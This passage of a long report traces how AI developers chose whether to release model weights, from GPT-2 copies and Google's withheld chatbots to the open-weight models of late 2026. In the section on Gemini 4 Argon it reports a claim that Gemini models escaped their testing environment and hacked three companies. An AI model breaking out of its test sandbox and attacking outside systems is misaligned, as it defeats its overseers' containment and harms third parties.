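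Neither Salesforce nor the Brown students consulted OpenAI's policy team. The students had emailed technical questions to the GPT-2 researchers and received no reply, so OpenAI missed a chance to give them the arguments it had given Leahy.

### Companies that waited

Several companies could have undermined OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 by releasing large models of their own, but they chose not to. Hugging Face trained its own GPT-2 soon after the announcement, and said in May that it would not release a larger version until OpenAI did. An employee told Shevlane that doing otherwise would have been unfair to OpenAI, since the company had borrowed heavily from its work, and that they expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway. AI21, an Israeli company, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. It thought OpenAI exaggerated the danger of fake news but said it respected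 colleagues who had "thought hard about these issues".

In the summer, the chip-maker Nvidia built Megatron, a model with 8.3 billion weights, and published its code but not its weights. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity. Facebook researchers, working with Harvard, also withheld a model with 1.4 billion weights.

Shevlane argues that companies found it easier to cooperate because their managers can stop an employee from publishing and their lawyers and publicity staff worry about the consequences. Universities have much less control over their researchers, and there are many research groups, with nearly 500 organisations contributing papers to one leading AI conference in 2020. His explanation fits most of these cases, but CTRL came from a company with all of those staff, and a delay of this kind ends when even one capable group disagrees with it.

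### Free computers from Google

Four copying projects released or announced a model of GPT-2's full size: Grover, Leahy's model, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL. All four used Google's cloud computers. Google ran a programme that lent its own AI chips, called TPUs, to researchers and start-ups for free. Leahy had nearly given up because his chips had too little memory. When he mentioned this to the programme's staff, they offered him a "pod", a large group of linked chips.

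Leahy guessed that somebody at Google found it funny. Gokaslan's explanation is more convincing. Programmers have to adapt a large model's code to a particular kind of chip, so anyone who builds on that code later will find it easiest to rent the same kind. For a while it was much simpler to train a model like GPT-2 on TPUs than on Nvidia's processors, and Google wanted published work that showed this. Nvidia had the same reason to publish Megatron's code. Gokaslan recalled that, after Leahy had attracted attention, Google's staff asked the Brown students to release their model quietly.

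So a developer that wants to keep a model scarce may need both other laboratories and hardware companies to cooperate, but hardware companies make money when more people train large models.

The free computing Google provided also explains why reports of the cost of copying GPT-2 vary so widely. Some give the market price of the computing, some include failed experiments, and one counts only what a student paid.

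| Figure | Project | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| €600–800 | Leahy | His own spending, mostly on preparing data and testing code |
| Under $10,000 | OpenGPT-2 | Gokaslan's guess for one training run lasting over a month, with no experiments |
| $25,000 | Grover | Chip rental for one two-week run of the largest model; collecting the data cost $10,000 more |
| $43,000 | Leahy | His estimate of the value of the computing he used |
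| $50,000 | OpenGPT-2 | One run at cloud prices |
| $500,000 | OpenGPT-2 | All the free computing the project used, including ten trained models |

For somebody who already had working code, $25,000 to $50,000 is the fairest estimate of the cost. The students removed the $500,000 figure from their post because the first of their ten models was the best, which they thought made the figure misleading. But they could not have known that until they had trained the others, and someone copying the model without Grover's settings might have needed several attempts. None of the figures includes wages.

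The price has since fallen sharply. Willison wrote in June 2024 that anyone could train a "GPT-2 class" model from scratch for around $20. He did not say which size of GPT-2 he meant. The smallest has about a twelfth as many weights as the largest, so comparing his figure directly with the $50,000 run could exaggerate the fall.

### Four to seven months

Shevlane estimates that a malicious person had to wait about four to seven months after OpenAI's announcement to download a model similar to the largest GPT-2. The range seems to reflect when three such models became available. A person with a plausible email address could probably have obtained Grover by late May, somewhat less than four months after the announcement. OpenGPT-2 appeared after six months and CTRL after seven.

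The delay came partly from the difficulty of the work and partly from restraint. If Zellers and colleagues had put their largest model online as soon as they finished it, the wait would have ended in late May. Their decision to withhold it kept such a model off public websites for nearly three more months. Leahy's decision to withhold his model probably added no delay, given the state it was in.

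The estimate applies to people who could download a model but not build one. The groups that told OpenAI about their own replications did not have to wait, and a government or a well-funded criminal group could have built a copy without telling anyone. Solaiman and colleagues accepted in their report that OpenAI could not rely on secrecy to stop "motivated actors" once it had described GPT-2 and published a small version.

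OpenAI may also have shortened the delay by giving the Washington team and Leahy a reason to build copies. Withholding the model still gained some time, because there would have been no delay if OpenAI had published the largest model in February.

### The lag in 2026

The same question now arises for every leading model whose developer withholds the weights. People who study it usually measure how long open-weight models take to match a closed model's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) defines the lag as the open model's release date minus the earliest date on which a closed model scored at least as high on the same test.

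GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 51 on an index of general ability in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached that level. But GPT-5.4 was no longer the best closed model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60, and nobody could yet say how long open-weight models would take to match it.

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They used Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a gap of three months and 7 points, but the difference between the two estimates is too small to show that closed models' lead is growing.

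These averages hide differences between tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of about seven months on a test in which models reason about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. Public tests may also overrate open models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares results on public tests with results on tests whose questions are kept private, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This may be because developers tune their models to questions they can see. The post also says that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the original, making the gap look larger than it is.

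The delay has also varied between models. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a set of machine-learning tasks, Meta's open Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. But DeepSeek published R1, the first really capable open model trained to work through problems step by step, only four months after OpenAI introduced the approach with o1-preview.

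For anyone worried about misuse, general ability matters less than ability at particular dangerous tasks. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Shevlane's estimate for GPT-2 was also four to seven months, but he estimated how long one model stayed scarce when many groups could afford to copy it, whereas AISI compared the best models of rival companies.

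AISI and its American counterpart later tested a newer Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. This could still be consistent with the shorter lag, because when closed models improve quickly, an open model can be only a few months behind and still score much lower.

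### Learning from a rival's answers

A company can catch up faster by training on the output of a stronger model, a method called distillation. The company sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the answers include reasoning steps, its model can learn those too. The company must still start with a capable model, but it spends less on finding out what good answers look like, which may have taken the first developer a great deal of expert labour and experiment.

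Distillation weakens the protection a developer gets from withholding its weights, because a rival needs only the model's answers, which the developer sells to customers. The developer can forbid distillation and close suspicious accounts, but a distiller's questions may look like those of any busy customer. The copy is likely to be best at the kinds of tasks the distiller asked about. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak hacking results. That would make sense if closed models refused most hacking requests and so gave a distiller few examples to learn from, but outsiders can't easily confirm it.

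### What a few months are worth

OpenAI hoped to use its delay with GPT-2 to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to language models, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. Researchers can do useful testing in six months, but teaching the public to be suspicious of fluent writing takes much longer, and a six-month delay could have done little to help with that.

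The delay was also least effective against the people OpenAI had most reason to fear, because a state that wanted automated propaganda could easily afford the $50,000 to train a model. Amateurs who could not train one had to wait, but OpenAI's own monitoring suggested that they were not doing much with the smaller models. The four to seven months therefore probably prevented little harm, while most outside researchers had to work without the full model. When a model costs millions to train, more of the people who would misuse it have to wait for somebody to publish one.

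Computer security offers the clearest case for a short delay. If a closed model can find a software flaw several months before any open model can, the software's maker can use it to find and repair the flaw first. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. But the delay helps only if the maker gets early access to the closed model and customers install the repair. A hospital that updates its computers once a year would still be exposed when an equally capable open model appeared four months after the closed one.

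## Why did Google not release its Transformer-based systems?

Google published the Transformer architecture in a 2017 paper, *Attention Is All You Need*. It released the weights of BERT in 2018 and those of T5 in October 2019. The largest version of T5 had 11 billion weights, about seven times as many as the GPT-2 model that OpenAI was still withholding.

Researchers mostly used BERT and T5 as parts of other programs. BERT fills gaps in a sentence and can help sort text into categories, while T5 turns one piece of text into another, for example by translating or summarising it. Google was much more guarded about systems that could hold a conversation or produce a picture on request. Until 2023 it mostly neither published the weights of these systems nor opened websites where people could use them.

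### Meena

In January 2020 Google announced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights trained on 341 gigabytes of public social media conversations. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) describes how Google compared Meena with other chatbots. People held about 100 conversations with each chatbot, and paid workers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to what the person had just written. If somebody mentions loving tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but would suit almost any remark, so it isn't specific.

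A chatbot's score was the average of the two percentages. Meena scored 79% and people scored 86%. MIT Technology Review reported that Mitsuku, which had won a well-known chatbot prize four years running, scored 56%.

Adiwardana and Luong wrote in their post that Google would not release a demonstration for the time being because safety and bias were difficult problems. Google was still weighing the risks and benefits of publishing the weights, and might do so "in the coming months" to help other researchers.

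This order of preference is strange if Google's main worry was harm to the public, because it could have switched off a demonstration or filtered its replies but could have done nothing about downloaded weights. The order makes more sense if Google was also worried about its reputation. A member of the public who got an offensive reply on a Google website could send a screenshot to the newspapers, whereas a researcher who got one from a downloaded model would treat it as an experimental result.

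The safety concern was plausible, because a chatbot trained on social media could easily have repeated the abuse in its training data. But Adiwardana and Luong gave no figures for safety or bias. They measured only whether the chatbot's replies made sense and were specific, and left factual accuracy for later work.

Google never published Meena's weights. Facebook researchers who built a rival chatbot noted in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) that Google had also withheld its test conversations and the exact wording of the questions it put to the judges. *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022) complained that no research group could reproduce Meena's results. Google did publish sample conversations. It also thanked Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, for comments on drafts of the Meena paper, so it does not seem to have been hiding the method from competitors.

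### Refusing quietly

OpenAI had hurried to announce GPT-2 partly to speak before Google did. A year later, Google withheld more than OpenAI had and explained much less. Only months earlier, Google's cloud business had let the people copying GPT-2 use its chips for free, so the company was not following a single policy.

Microsoft and Facebook made similar choices. Shevlane lists several, which he calls quiet decisions, and none of the researchers behind them would give him an interview.

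- **DialoGPT.** In 2019 Microsoft published the weights of this chatbot, which it had trained on Reddit conversations, but left out a small piece of code needed to turn the model's predictions into replies. Its researchers warned that the model could still produce offensive or biased answers.
- **Turing-NLG.** In February 2020 Microsoft announced this language model, with 17 billion weights, and did not publish them. Cameron, Shevlane's senior source at OpenAI, attributed this to concern about the risks of generated text.
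- **Pluribus.** Facebook withheld this poker program, which could beat the best human players, because people could have used it to cheat at online poker.

Facebook had the clearest justification for withholding Pluribus, because it could identify who would misuse the program, how they would do it, and which players would lose money. Microsoft's precaution with DialoGPT was weak by comparison, because other programmers had already written code that did the same job, and one of the model's developers linked to it.

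The missing code did inconvenience honest users, including researchers at Google. The Meena paper, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), explains that Google's team had to reconstruct Microsoft's way of generating replies from its published description. They could not test DialoGPT at its best, because Microsoft had also withheld a second model that helped choose among possible replies.

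Shevlane thinks that the large laboratories' internal reviews of papers explain some of these refusals. OpenAI had made companies more alert to the publicity a risky release might bring. "We've changed the press dynamics", Cameron told him, meaning that companies could no longer expect the press to treat a new AI system as simply good news.

Managers can also use internal review to hold back criticism. In 2020 Google's reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher at the company, not to publish a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper fell short of its academic standards, but many onlookers suspected that it wanted to suppress discussion of the risks. Gebru left, and she and Google disagreed about whether she had resigned or been dismissed. The dispute makes it harder to take Google's references to safety at face value, since a company that withheld models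 purely because they were risky would have had good reason to welcome a paper about the risks.

Google quietly declined to release its systems and so avoided the accusations of hype that OpenAI had faced. But it said little about its reasons, which made them harder for outsiders to challenge in detail than the ones OpenAI had published.

### LaMDA, PaLM and the image generators

Google presented Meena's successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. The paper *LaMDA* (2022) gives much better evidence for caution than the Meena post did. LaMDA's developers found that enlarging the model, which had up to 137 billion weights, improved its conversation more than its safety or accuracy, so a bigger chatbot could become more convincing without becoming equally more truthful.

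To make LaMDA safer, Google's researchers paid workers to label a small number of replies and used the labels to train a filter that removed unsafe replies before users saw them. To make it more accurate, they let it consult a search system, a translator and a calculator, so that it could base its answers on sources instead of merely sounding right. They called the filter "promising" but did not claim to have solved either problem.

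In August 2022 Google began letting small groups of people try LaMDA through an app named AI Test Kitchen, without releasing the model's weights. Users could try it only on set tasks, one of which was a conversation limited to the subject of dogs.

Google was more explicit about why it withheld its image generators. When it announced Imagen in May 2022, it said it would not release the code or a public demonstration because people might misuse them. It had also trained Imagen partly on pictures and captions from the web, which included pornography and racist slurs, and early tests showed a bias towards lighter skin and Western stereotypes of men's and women's jobs. A month later it decided not to release Parti, another image generator, without further safeguards. Google's restraint did not keep image generators from the public for long, because Stability AI published Stable Diffusion that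 August.

PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights that Google described in April 2022, also stayed inside the company at first. Its developers documented biased and toxic output and advised further checks before anyone built it into a product. In March 2023 Google began offering PaLM to outside programmers through an API but did not release its weights.

### A question from the staff

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. At a Google staff meeting soon afterwards, one of the most popular questions was whether the company had missed an opportunity, since it had had LaMDA "for a while". According to CNBC's report, which Newsio (2022) republished, chief executive Sundar Pichai and AI head Jeff Dean replied that Google had similar technology but that mistakes would harm it more, because people have to be able to trust what Google tells them. Billions of people used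 its search engine, while ChatGPT had just passed a million users. According to Gizmodo, the executives also feared damage to Google's reputation if it released such models too quickly.

Google's executives argued that chatbots made things up, and that this could hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. They were speaking to worried employees and had an interest in making the delay sound prudent, but they still admitted to a commercial motive that the Meena announcement had left out.

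Google changed course within ten weeks, announcing Bard, a chatbot based on a smaller version of LaMDA, in February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Mollman (2023) reported in *Fortune* that staff questioned Pichai about the company's plans after what he called a "demoralizing" demonstration.

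The speed of the change is the best evidence about Google's motives. Nobody had stopped chatbots from inventing facts between November and February. But ChatGPT had given Google more to lose by waiting, and had made a release less embarrassing by showing that people would put up with a chatbot's mistakes. If safety alone had kept LaMDA from the public, a rival's launch should not have made it ready for release. Still, the Bard advertisement showed that the executives were right about the damage an error could do.

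In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced historically absurd pictures, such as Nazi soldiers of several races, after Google had tried to make its images of people more diverse. Fortune (2024) reported a call for Pichai's resignation. Google co-founder Sergey Brin admitted that the company did not know why the model leaned left in many cases, and said that rival models would also give strange answers if people tested them thoroughly. Google had withheld Imagen partly because of bias, and two years later the company still had trouble correcting bias in its models.

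In 2022, Pichai's reason for waiting was the public's trust. By November 2025 he was asking more of users, who he said had to learn what the tools were good at and "not blindly trust everything they say" (quoted in Tubefilter, 2025).

### Was Google protecting search?

Google earns most of its money from advertising, much of it shown beside search results. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to look at links and advertisements. 9to5Google (2022) noted that some people in the industry already expected chatbots to replace Google's search engine. TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* reported that Brian Nowak, a Morgan Stanley analyst, described a persistent fear that language models would take some of Google's market and disrupt its position as people's entry point to the internet.

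The threat to search gave Google a motive to delay, but the evidence that it acted on that motive is circumstantial. The threat was also a reason to launch a chatbot before somebody else did, and Google treated it that way after ChatGPT came out. Protecting search doesn't explain why Google withheld the image generators Imagen and Parti, or why it had published BERT, which a rival search engine could use. Fear for search may have made managers more receptive to the other arguments for waiting, but it is less convincing as the main reason.

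The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, and Daniel De Freitas, who had led the work on Meena, had repeatedly pressed Google to give outsiders access to their chatbot. Executives reportedly refused, at least once because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. If the report is right, executives gave safety as a reason in private as well as in public, which is some evidence that they meant it. Shazeer and De Freitas left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbots to the public in September 2022. In 2024 Google paid Character.AI for a licence to its technology and hired both men back.

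Brin was blunter in a December 2025 talk, published as Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025). He said that Google had "messed up" by not taking the Transformer seriously enough after the 2017 paper and not spending enough on computing power. He also said that it had been "too scared" to bring chatbots to people because chatbots "say dumb things", and he congratulated OpenAI on going ahead.

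Brin's account fits what Pichai and Dean told the staff, and he mentioned neither search nor malicious use. But it is limited as evidence, because he gave up his executive post at Alphabet in December 2019, a month before the Meena announcement, and was speaking three years after ChatGPT had shown that release was the more successful choice. In the same talk, he regretted having rushed Google Glass, the company's computerised spectacles, to market before they were cheap or polished enough. Google had been mocked for launching Glass too early, which gave it some reason to hesitate over a chatbot.

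The evidence suggests that Google kept chatbots from the public mainly to protect its reputation, which factual errors and offensive replies were most likely to damage. Once Google was selling access to its models, it had a commercial reason to withhold their weights, because publishing them would have given competitors the product.

### Gemma, and fewer papers

In February 2024 Google published the weights of Gemma, a family of small models based on the same research as Gemini, its main series. It did not publish the weights of the larger Gemini models. The first two Gemma models had about two billion and seven billion weights, so people could run them on a good personal computer. Google had released Gemma 4 by 2026.

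Google also became less willing to publish its research. The *Washington Post* reported in 2023 that Dean had told researchers to share papers only after Google had turned the work into products. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, was waiting six months before publishing generative AI papers it considered strategic. If Google had applied such a rule in 2017, OpenAI might have had to wait to use the Transformer.

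### Thirteen days with Argon

On 30 September 2026 Google announced its most capable model to date. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a model for programming, office work and defence against hackers. At first Google gave it only to early testers and members of its Fairwind Program, which Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* describes as a scheme for governments and trusted partners who need Google's strongest security tools.

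Google's reason was far more specific than the one it had given for Meena. Argon can find and repair software flaws by itself, a skill also useful to intruders. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google had used Argon to find a flaw in software that hospitals around the world rely on. The flaw exposed personal information, and other leading models had missed it. Google was also taking part in a voluntary American scheme that gives the government access to models before release.

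The trusted defenders, who repair software, got early access to a version of Gemini 4 Argon without the guardrails that limit its use for hacking, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. Gulf News' *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon AI for global developers and businesses* (2026) dates the general release to 13 October, thirteen days after the announcement, which left defenders little time to find and repair the flaws in a large program. After that, they depend mainly on the guardrails in the public version.

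Limiting who can use a model also does not prevent accidents during the developer's own tests. Engadget mentions a *Wall Street Journal* report from September that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies.

Models still made factual errors, though fewer than before. Engadget reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had measured a "hallucination rate" of 15% for Argon, the lowest among leading models, compared with 54% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google no longer treated such errors as a reason to withhold a model.

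As of 13 October, programmers and businesses could pay to use Gemini 4 Argon through Google's computers, and individuals needed a Pro or Ultra subscription. People with free accounts still had no access, as Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* pointed out, although the page title of Kavukcuoglu's post that day was "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone".

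## Who published large models after GPT-2, and who stopped?

The first downloadable rivals to GPT-3 came from EleutherAI, a noncommercial group of volunteers who met on the chat service Discord. Connor Leahy, the student who had decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2, helped to found it in July 2020. The group published GPT-Neo in March 2021, GPT-J that June and GPT-NeoX in February 2022. The largest versions had 2.7 billion, 6 billion and 20 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

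Leahy explained in 2021 why he now favoured publishing. He thought OpenAI had done most of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper, because this showed every well-funded group that a model of that size would work. He also argued that independent researchers, who could not afford to build one, needed the weights to study how such models go wrong. He remained worried about AI, and by 2023 he was running a safety company, Conjecture, and campaigning for limits on AI development.

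BLOOM followed in July 2022. More than 1,000 researchers built it through BigScience, a project coordinated by Hugging Face, and trained it on a French public supercomputer. It had 176 billion weights and covered 46 human languages, many of which commercial developers had neglected. The researchers wanted to show that a public collaboration could build a model of GPT-3's size and document the process.

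EleutherAI and BigScience disagreed about licences. EleutherAI used Apache 2.0 and the similar MIT licence, which let anyone use, change and sell the work if they keep the copyright notices. BigScience wrote a "responsible AI licence" that forbade a list of uses, including medical advice and decisions about asylum, and required anyone who shared an altered version to forbid the same uses.

### Stability AI runs short of money

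Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 under a similar licence, which allowed commercial use but banned a list of harmful uses. Emad Mostaque's argument against control by unelected entities also suited his business. OpenAI already had a well-known image generator, DALL-E 2, and a start-up would have struggled to charge for a less famous one. Giving the model away won Stability AI a large following within weeks, and the company raised $101 million in October.

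Stability AI had trouble earning money because anyone could run its main product for free. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March 2024, while the company was making heavy losses. Later that year, the company published Stable Diffusion 3 Medium under terms that required businesses with more than $1 million in annual revenue to buy a licence.

### LLaMA gets out

Meta was cautious about releasing its first large models. In May 2022 it offered the largest version of OPT, its counterpart to GPT-3, to approved researchers for non-commercial work, and let anyone download the smaller ones. It released LLaMA on the same terms in February 2023, except that researchers had to apply for every size. Meta reported that the version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3 on most tests, even though it could run on a single good graphics processor and GPT-3 needed a rack of them.

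On 3 March somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous forum, and someone else proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page. Meta sent takedown requests to websites hosting the files and kept its application process, but copies continued to circulate. Within two weeks a Bulgarian programmer, Georgi Gerganov, had written software that ran LLaMA on a laptop, and a Stanford team had spent less than $600 fine-tuning the smallest version to follow instructions. The Stanford team had obtained its copy legitimately, so not everything people did with LLaMA that spring depended on the leak.

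In June two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the company had assessed the risk. A Google engineer argued in an internal memo, which itself leaked in May, that the model's leak had made Meta the clear winner because programmers around the world were now improving its design for free.

Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023 and let most businesses use it. The company had already seen what outsiders did with the leaked weights of the first LLaMA, which probably made the decision easier, though it never said the leak had changed its policy.

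Zuckerberg gave his reasons in a July 2024 essay, when Meta released the largest Llama 3.1 model. He argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that they would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also wrote that Meta, which sells advertising, did not depend on selling access to models as closed developers did. He complained about the restrictions Apple had placed on Meta's phone apps, and wanted Meta to have a good model that no rival could take away or overcharge it for.

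### Mistral and DeepSeek

Two of the researchers who had built LLaMA left Meta in 2023 and founded the French company Mistral with Arthur Mensch, formerly of DeepMind. That September, Mistral released its first model, a small one, under the Apache 2.0 license. The company was months old and had no customers, so it could give a model away to become known without losing sales. In February 2024 it launched a stronger model, Mistral Large, but did not publish the weights. It published the weights of Large 2 that July, but businesses had to pay to use them. It returned to Apache 2.0 for Large 3 in December 2025.

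DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its research. In January 2025 it published its R1 model under the MIT licence and explicitly allowed others to train their own models on R1's answers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that publishing earns respect and so attracts talented staff. DeepSeek could afford to publish its models because the hedge fund did not need income from them straight away.

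### OpenAI changes its mind twice

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, design, training data or the amount of computing it had used. It gave two reasons in its technical report, competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for the moment, but that safety would matter more later. He said of the company's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." He expected it to be obvious to everyone within a few years that publishing powerful AI was unwise.

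OpenAI was now selling the best language model available, which suggests a commercial motive, but Sutskever had held this view since at least 2016, when the company had nothing to sell. In an email to Elon Musk that year, which OpenAI made public in 2024, he wrote that the company should become less open as it got closer to building very capable AI. In the same email, he called sharing the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

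On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek published R1, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the company would release any model weights. Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on this. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that the issue wasn't the company's highest priority.

OpenAI released two gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 license on 5 August 2025, after delaying them for safety tests. They were its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2. Altman said he wanted people to build on American AI shaped by democratic values. Two days later, OpenAI launched GPT-5, its best model, without releasing its weights. It wanted to compete with free models without giving away the product that earned most of its money.

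### Meta closes, then reopens

Llama 4 disappointed many developers when Meta published it in April 2025. Meta also faced accusations of manipulating test results, which a company executive denied. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, and he spent heavily on a new team, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

Meta released the team's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 without its weights (*Introducing Muse Spark*, Meta, 2026). People could use it through the Meta AI app and website, with WhatsApp, Instagram and other Meta products to follow. Only partners Meta selected could send it requests from their own software, through a "private preview" of an API. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made Muse Spark more restricted than its rivals' models, which any business could pay to use. Meta said it hoped to publish later versions.

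There are two compatible explanations for the closure. *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, a Reuters report in Business Standard, attributes the change of strategy to the poor reception of Llama 4. *Life After Llama*, a commentary on the launch, suggests that Meta was building what its own products needed and preparing to compete for business customers, which free weights would have made harder. Neither explanation involves a new danger. Muse Spark was also not ahead of its competitors. According to Fortune (2026), even the updated version that Meta released in July trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one coding test.

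On 10 August Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion weights that runs on a personal computer. Meta trained it partly on the output of Muse Spark and released it under Apache 2.0, as Mynavi News reported in *Meta、PCで動く300億パラメータAI「Muse Glimmer」公開* (2026). In an essay that day, Zuckerberg warned again about a few companies or governments controlling advanced AI. He also argued that most other laboratories build AI for institutions, which will gain power over individuals if those laboratories lead. In *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, Chan (2026) suggested he may have meant OpenAI and Anthropic.

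These arguments were much the same as in 2024, and they had been just as true in April, when Meta kept Muse Spark closed. But the market had changed by August. Reuters noted that businesses were tired of rising AI bills and uneasy about security incidents involving closed models, while Chinese companies supplied the leading alternatives.

On 15 October Meta published the 816 billion weights of a larger model, Muse Spark Open. It is a "mixture of experts", meaning it uses only some of its weights for each word, in this case 42 billion. That makes it faster, but the computer still has to hold all the weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it at home on two Apple Mac Studio computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each.

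By then Meta had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and intended to keep it proprietary. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI laboratory, cited security and performance as reasons. Like OpenAI, Meta was now publishing its second-best model and selling or using its best.

### The leaders in December 2026

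Chinese companies publish the most capable open-weight models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model had 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier downloadable model. It ranked third in overall ability on Artificial Analysis's tests, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of its weights on 5 November.

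Mistral tried to take the lead between those two dates. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* that Mistral opened an API preview of Large 4, which has a trillion weights, on 6 October and promised to publish the weights on 27 October. It published them on 29 October, after three more weeks of training. Mistral called Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. On one independent index, though, Large 4 scored 48%, the same as GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, but used about half as much text per task. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a week later.

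Amazon joined in on 1 December with Ergo, its first open-weight model. Amazon (2026) ran several models on DeepSWE, a programming test, and published these scores:

| Model | Developer's country | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Open | 77.9 |
| Ergo | United States | Open | 74.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | Closed | 71.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | Closed | 71.2 |
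| GLM-5.3 | China | Open | 69.5 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | Open | 59.1 |
| Muse Spark Open | United States | Open | 56.6 |

Amazon put Kimi first even though it had an interest in the outcome. But the table makes open models look stronger than they are. On tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which it had kept out of Ergo's training data, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. The gap was also wide on Artificial Analysis's general index. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models between the two. Meta's was presumably Muse Wonder, which was not available to download.

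Measures of use are less consistent. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the year to July, Xinhua reported, citing the site's data. On OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to many models, Chinese laboratories handled 73% of the text in the week to 3 December and American ones 19%. But American models had 81% of the market for app downloads in the third quarter, according to an analysis cited in UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. Programmers looking for a cheap model evidently choose differently from people installing a chatbot on their phones.

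Chinese state media present the country's lead in open models as a matter of principle. Xinhua contrasts it with a Western "oligopoly" that monopolises AI's benefits, and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) has a similar theme. Chinese developers also have a business reason to publish weights. Many foreign companies would hesitate to send confidential data to a server in Beijing, but they can run downloaded weights on their own machines.

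### Who may sell the model?

In 2022 licences mostly restricted harmful uses. Newer ones concentrate on other companies' profits.

| Model | Main limits in the licence |
|---|---|
| GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Mistral 7B, gpt-oss, Muse Glimmer (Apache 2.0); GPT-Neo, DeepSeek R1 (MIT) | Almost none; users must keep the notices |
| BLOOM, the first Stable Diffusion | A list of forbidden uses, which also binds later versions |
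| OPT-175B, the first LLaMA | Approved researchers only; no commercial use |
| Llama 2 | Special permission for companies with over 700 million monthly users; no training of other models on its output |
| Llama 4 | The same user limit; no rights for companies based in the European Union to build with it; credit to Llama required |
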